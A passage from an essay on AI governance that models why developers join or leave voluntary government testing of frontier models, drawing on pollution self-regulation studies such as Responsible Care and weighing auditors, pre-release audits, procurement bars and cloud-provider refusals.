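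Raising the penalty for everyone may not solve this. If both costs double to 2,000 while outsiders have only a 10% chance of being caught, the comparison is 250 against 400, and the company has more reason to stay out than before. Higher penalties for everyone encourage participation only if q is greater than p, that is, if officials are more likely to catch a problem outside the scheme than testers are to find one inside it.

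The companies most likely to leave are the ones whose models officials most need to examine. A developer with a 5% chance of a bad finding would take part even if officials never caught outsiders, because its expected loss of 50 is no larger than the benefit. A developer with a 50% chance expects to lose 500 and would stay out even when q is 20%. A dangerous model may be easier to catch because it is more likely to cause a visible incident, but officials would then catch it only after the incident.

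The simple condition assumes that a company in the scheme is safe from later action, but government testing before launch did not protect Fable 5. If taking part does not reduce the chance of a later order, the company faces the same risk either way and the q × N term cancels out. The comparison becomes 50 against 200, so the company stays out however good officials are at catching outsiders. A safe harbour would bring the term back, but BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the June executive order does not provide one.

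Delay matters too, because it affects companies whose models pass. In June, Dean Ball argued in *What Should Be Done* that a developer recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. If each day of delay cost a company $4 million in profit, an invented figure, a 13-day wait like the one for GPT-5.6 would cost $52 million and wipe out the benefit in the example. Ball now works at OpenAI, though he wrote that the views were not the company's. He expected officials to keep refusing until they had a safety standard, but they agreed to the wide release of GPT-5.6 in July, before they had finished the framework.

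Governments elsewhere have given companies stronger reasons to join voluntary pollution programmes. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, certified firms can in effect delay inspections and possible fines, which raises the benefit of joining. Regulators in Japan and Europe have threatened stricter rules, which makes staying out less attractive. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) give both examples.

The model leaves out a lot. Companies don't know p or q and may guess that their own AI model is fine. They also deal with the same officials over many AI models, so a company might submit one even when it expects to lose by doing so, to protect its relations with those officials. Testing can reveal a flaw that the company is glad to fix, or produce a document that helps someone sue the company. Most importantly, the condition includes only the company's gains and losses. If an AI model could do $10 billion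 of damage to hospitals and the developer would pay for very little of it, the best choice for the developer may be terrible for everyone else.

### How an arrangement stops working

A company that joins a scheme this year may have reason to leave it the next. It can withdraw, which is at least easy to see. When Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI in September, the press noticed and Parliament asked questions, even though the White House may have been responsible.

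Rewritten promises attract less attention. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, but the policy had shown signs of weakness well before then. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) pointed to a footnote in an earlier version that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or nearly reached, a dangerous capability without adequate protection. The footnote showed that the promise depended partly on competitors' behaviour.

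A company can also stay in a scheme but provide less. It might hand over a model two days before launch, or withhold the details testers need to interpret a result. This is hard for outsiders to detect, because the company can still truthfully say that the government tested its model. Companies can also give the public less information. Ayobami notes that Google initially released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and limits, despite having committed to publish such information.

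Governments cause other failures. CAISI lost two directors within a few months, and Ball adds that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic announced Mythos. They were not allowed to communicate with other agencies. Developers could have fully honoured their agreements during those weeks without the government learning much.

An arrangement that rests on an executive order or a friendly minister can end when the government changes, or even when the same government changes its mind. Ball recalls a draft executive order, leaked about seven months before he wrote, that dismissed catastrophic AI risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The same administration then forced a model offline because of such a risk. A statute is harder to reverse, but officials can still choose not to enforce it or not to hire anyone who could.

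Competitors outside the scheme can undermine it even when everyone inside keeps their promises. Ayobami describes two developers with similar models, one that pauses because its threshold is low and another that releases its model because its threshold is higher. In 2025, for example, Meta's framework required safeguards only if a model had all the abilities needed for a particular threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might have acted when a model had some of them.

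The more cautious developer can lose customers because of this difference. In the earlier example, suppose the company loses $60 million in sales to a competitor outside the scheme by taking part. The benefit falls from 50 to −10. Even with a 20% chance of being caught outside, the comparison is now 190 against 200, so the company leaves. Such competition can therefore cause the other failures by giving a company a reason to withdraw, weaken its promises or hand over less.

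### Persuasion backed by a penalty

Regulators of factories, food and taxes have faced these problems for much longer than AI officials. The best-known answer is the pyramid of responses that Ayres and Braithwaite (1995) propose in *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator starts at the bottom by explaining the rules and persuading the company to follow them. If that fails, it sends warnings or imposes civil penalties, and it keeps criminal penalties and the loss of a licence for the top. *Brief book review responsive regulation transcending the deregulation debate* (2020) stresses that the gentle steps work only if the regulator is able and willing to take the severe ones.

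The approach is also called tit-for-tat, because the regulator gets tougher when a company resists and forgives the company when it cooperates. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite argues that regulators can rely more on persuasion when they also have severe penalties available, but he considers a range of smaller sanctions crucial too. Companies know that a regulator with only one enormous penalty may hesitate to use it over a modest violation.

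American officials can ask for tests of an AI model or shut it down, but they have few options in between that they can use quickly. Export law, for example, is not designed for milder steps such as a repair deadline with a daily fine. The European Commission has more options, from a request for documents to a recall.

In the theory, the top of the pyramid can be a licence or any other severe power that applies to the company whether or not it cooperates. This is why the NRC's ability to close a plant helped INPO. An open-weight model is harder to fit into the pyramid because the regulator starts gently, and the most important decision, releasing the weights, can't be reversed. Officials might have to start near the top for such a model.

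Braithwaite's website lists later studies as evidence that responsive regulation works, but a theorist's own list is a weak test of the theory. The chemical industry provides better evidence about what happens when the top of the pyramid is missing.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning.

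Responsible Care had much in common with AI companies' safety frameworks. Its codes required members to reduce pollution but let each company choose how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

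King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the government's public inventory of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business, because a large pesticide plant may pollute more than a small soap factory even if its managers are more careful.

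Dirtier firms were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but that comparison could use only the few firms that joined or left, so it doesn't show that the programme was harmless. They found no sign in any of their comparisons that the programme had helped.

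The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. After 1990, members kept cutting at about their old pace while non-members sped up, possibly because Responsible Care had shifted public attention to them. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and used statistical methods to correct for firms having chosen whether to join. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

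These results fit the participation condition well. Because the association expelled nobody, a bad finding had almost no consequences for a member. Any company that wanted to look respectable therefore had a reason to join, and the dirtiest firms had the most to gain. A scheme with harsh penalties would tend to lose the most dangerous companies if enforcement outside it were weak, while a scheme with no penalties may attract them. In either case, officials can't learn much about a company's safety just from whether it takes part.

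From 2005, the industry required all members to obtain certification from a third party. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on pollution on average. This is a reason to doubt that outside auditors would fix the White House accord. One plausible explanation is that a certifier can confirm that a company has a good management system without requiring it to pollute less. The Illinois audit of AI developers has a similar limit.

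Even weak self-regulation can be useful to an industry. Researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) asked people whether they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, and then asked again after describing voluntary action by companies. They concluded that self-regulation could be an effective corporate strategy, and that the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each did. If the same is true of AI, a one-page accord with six signatures may do more to reduce demand for a law than a strict promise by one company.

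King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", and they contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which had the NRC's backing. They studied only the chemical industry. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions publicly since 1987, so researchers could check which ones were improving, but there is no similar inventory of AI incidents. California will publish only anonymised summaries, which researchers won't be able to use to compare developers.

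### Watching or threatening

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep a promise to police themselves, using American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summarises the result as visibility mattering more than threats, although large penalties do improve compliance in general.

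This suggests that officials should spend more on detection before they ask for larger fines, which in the participation condition means raising q before N. They could pay for more testers, protect employees who report problems, and examine models after release as well as before. Outside researchers can help too, and Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows how quickly their findings can reach the government.

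Explicit threats may help less than they seem to. Jeffrey Kessler's warning about BIS's tools probably made refusal less likely, but a company that submits a model out of fear may do the minimum and volunteer nothing. This is compatible with Braithwaite's advice, since companies can know an agency has strong powers without an official threatening to use them.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, and concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement. Their earlier study, summarised in strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, found that self-policing was less likely to help companies with a history of violations. Even if a voluntary scheme works well for the developers with the best habits, it may therefore do very little about the others.

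### Four ways to fill the gap

Several designs are firmer than voluntary testing but stop short of licensing. Certified auditors and audits before release would mainly improve the test's findings. Procurement bars and refusals by cloud providers would penalise companies that ignored them.

Ball favours certified private auditors who would examine a company as a whole instead of approving each model. As with his earlier proposal to regulate developers instead of particular models, oversight would not have to restart with each release, which would avoid most of the delay that worries him. The evidence from Responsible Care suggests that certification needs to cover results as well as procedures, and that a company should face consequences for losing it. Even a company with excellent practices could build a model that is too dangerous to release.

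Compulsory audits before release would address that directly. Ayobami proposes common risk levels for all large developers, each with a fixed action. At the second-highest level, a company could not release the model unless safeguards reduced the risk to medium. At the highest, it would also have to stop developing the model until safeguards were in place. Government-accredited auditors would check the results, and the regulator could carry out its own audit if something looked wrong.

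Ayobami borrows part of this from banking. Before the 2008 crisis, American banks designed their own stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a recession. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve supplied standard scenarios, but banks could still use their own models to calculate the effects. AI regulators could similarly choose the tasks and let developers run the tests. Developers then couldn't make a model look safer by picking easier tasks, though they could still run the tests badly.

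If a failed audit bars a company from releasing its model, the auditor's approval is effectively a licence, but if the company may release the model anyway, the audit is closer to compulsory disclosure. A compromise would be to let the company release the model after a fixed period unless an official orders it to wait. The American AI Security Act contains a similar deadline.

Procurement bars tied to test results would use the government's power as a customer. An agency would refuse to buy a model that had failed, or that nobody had tested, and could require its contractors to do the same. This needs no general power over what companies sell, and everyone would know which companies had refused the test. In the original example, where outsiders had a 10% chance of being caught, suppose that companies without a passing result lose $120 million in government contracts:

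50 + 100 + 120 = 270

0.2 × 1,120 = 224

The company now submits its model. But if the government barred only models that had failed, and kept buying untested ones, the comparison would be 150 against 224, and the bar would give the company another reason to avoid the test.

Barring a developer from government contracts has little effect if it sells mostly to consumers, and officials could abuse the power to do so. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over the terms of a contract, not a failed safety test. To avoid a similar dispute, agencies would need to publish the test, apply the same limit to every supplier and let a barred company become eligible again by passing.

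Cloud providers could also refuse to run a model that had failed a test. Many developers train and run their models on rented computers, so a refusal could stop a model within hours. It might also limit the use of a large open-weight model, because most people who download one need to rent powerful machines to run it. A determined user could find another provider or use a smaller version, so refusals would slow the spread of a dangerous model but might not stop it.

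The main problem is who would decide. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, while Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and build competing models. These companies might be too lenient towards a partner or too strict with a rival. Agreeing to refuse service together could also expose them to an antitrust case. King and Lenox note that antitrust laws often limit how far an industry can punish its own members. A legal duty to act on an independent finding would reduce both problems, but it would make the cloud provider an enforcer for the government. Google and other developers with their own data centres would be largely unaffected unless the law covered them separately.

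### Why some companies want binding rules

OpenAI called in June for compulsory government testing of the most powerful models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator that can block a release. Both companies supported the Illinois audit law. A rule that applies to everyone can benefit a cautious company, because the company no longer loses sales to a competitor outside the scheme. In the earlier example, that would save it $60 million.

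Clear rules also help a company plan. Ball compares AI developers with the cryptocurrency industry, where even most committed libertarians came to prefer predictable regulation after the Biden administration's enforcement campaign. A developer can schedule a launch around a review it knows will take 30 days, but not around a private letter that might arrive on a Friday afternoon.

There are less admirable reasons to ask for regulation. Regulation can hold back smaller competitors, and a company that helps write a rule can steer it towards tests the company expects to pass. A general call for regulation also places no burden on a company until Congress produces a bill.

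A company's support for a power that officials could use against its own model is therefore more informative. Anthropic supported such a power even while Fable 5 was offline. OpenAI proposed compulsory testing, which is a smaller concession because a company could fail the test and release the model anyway, unless the law also let someone block the release.
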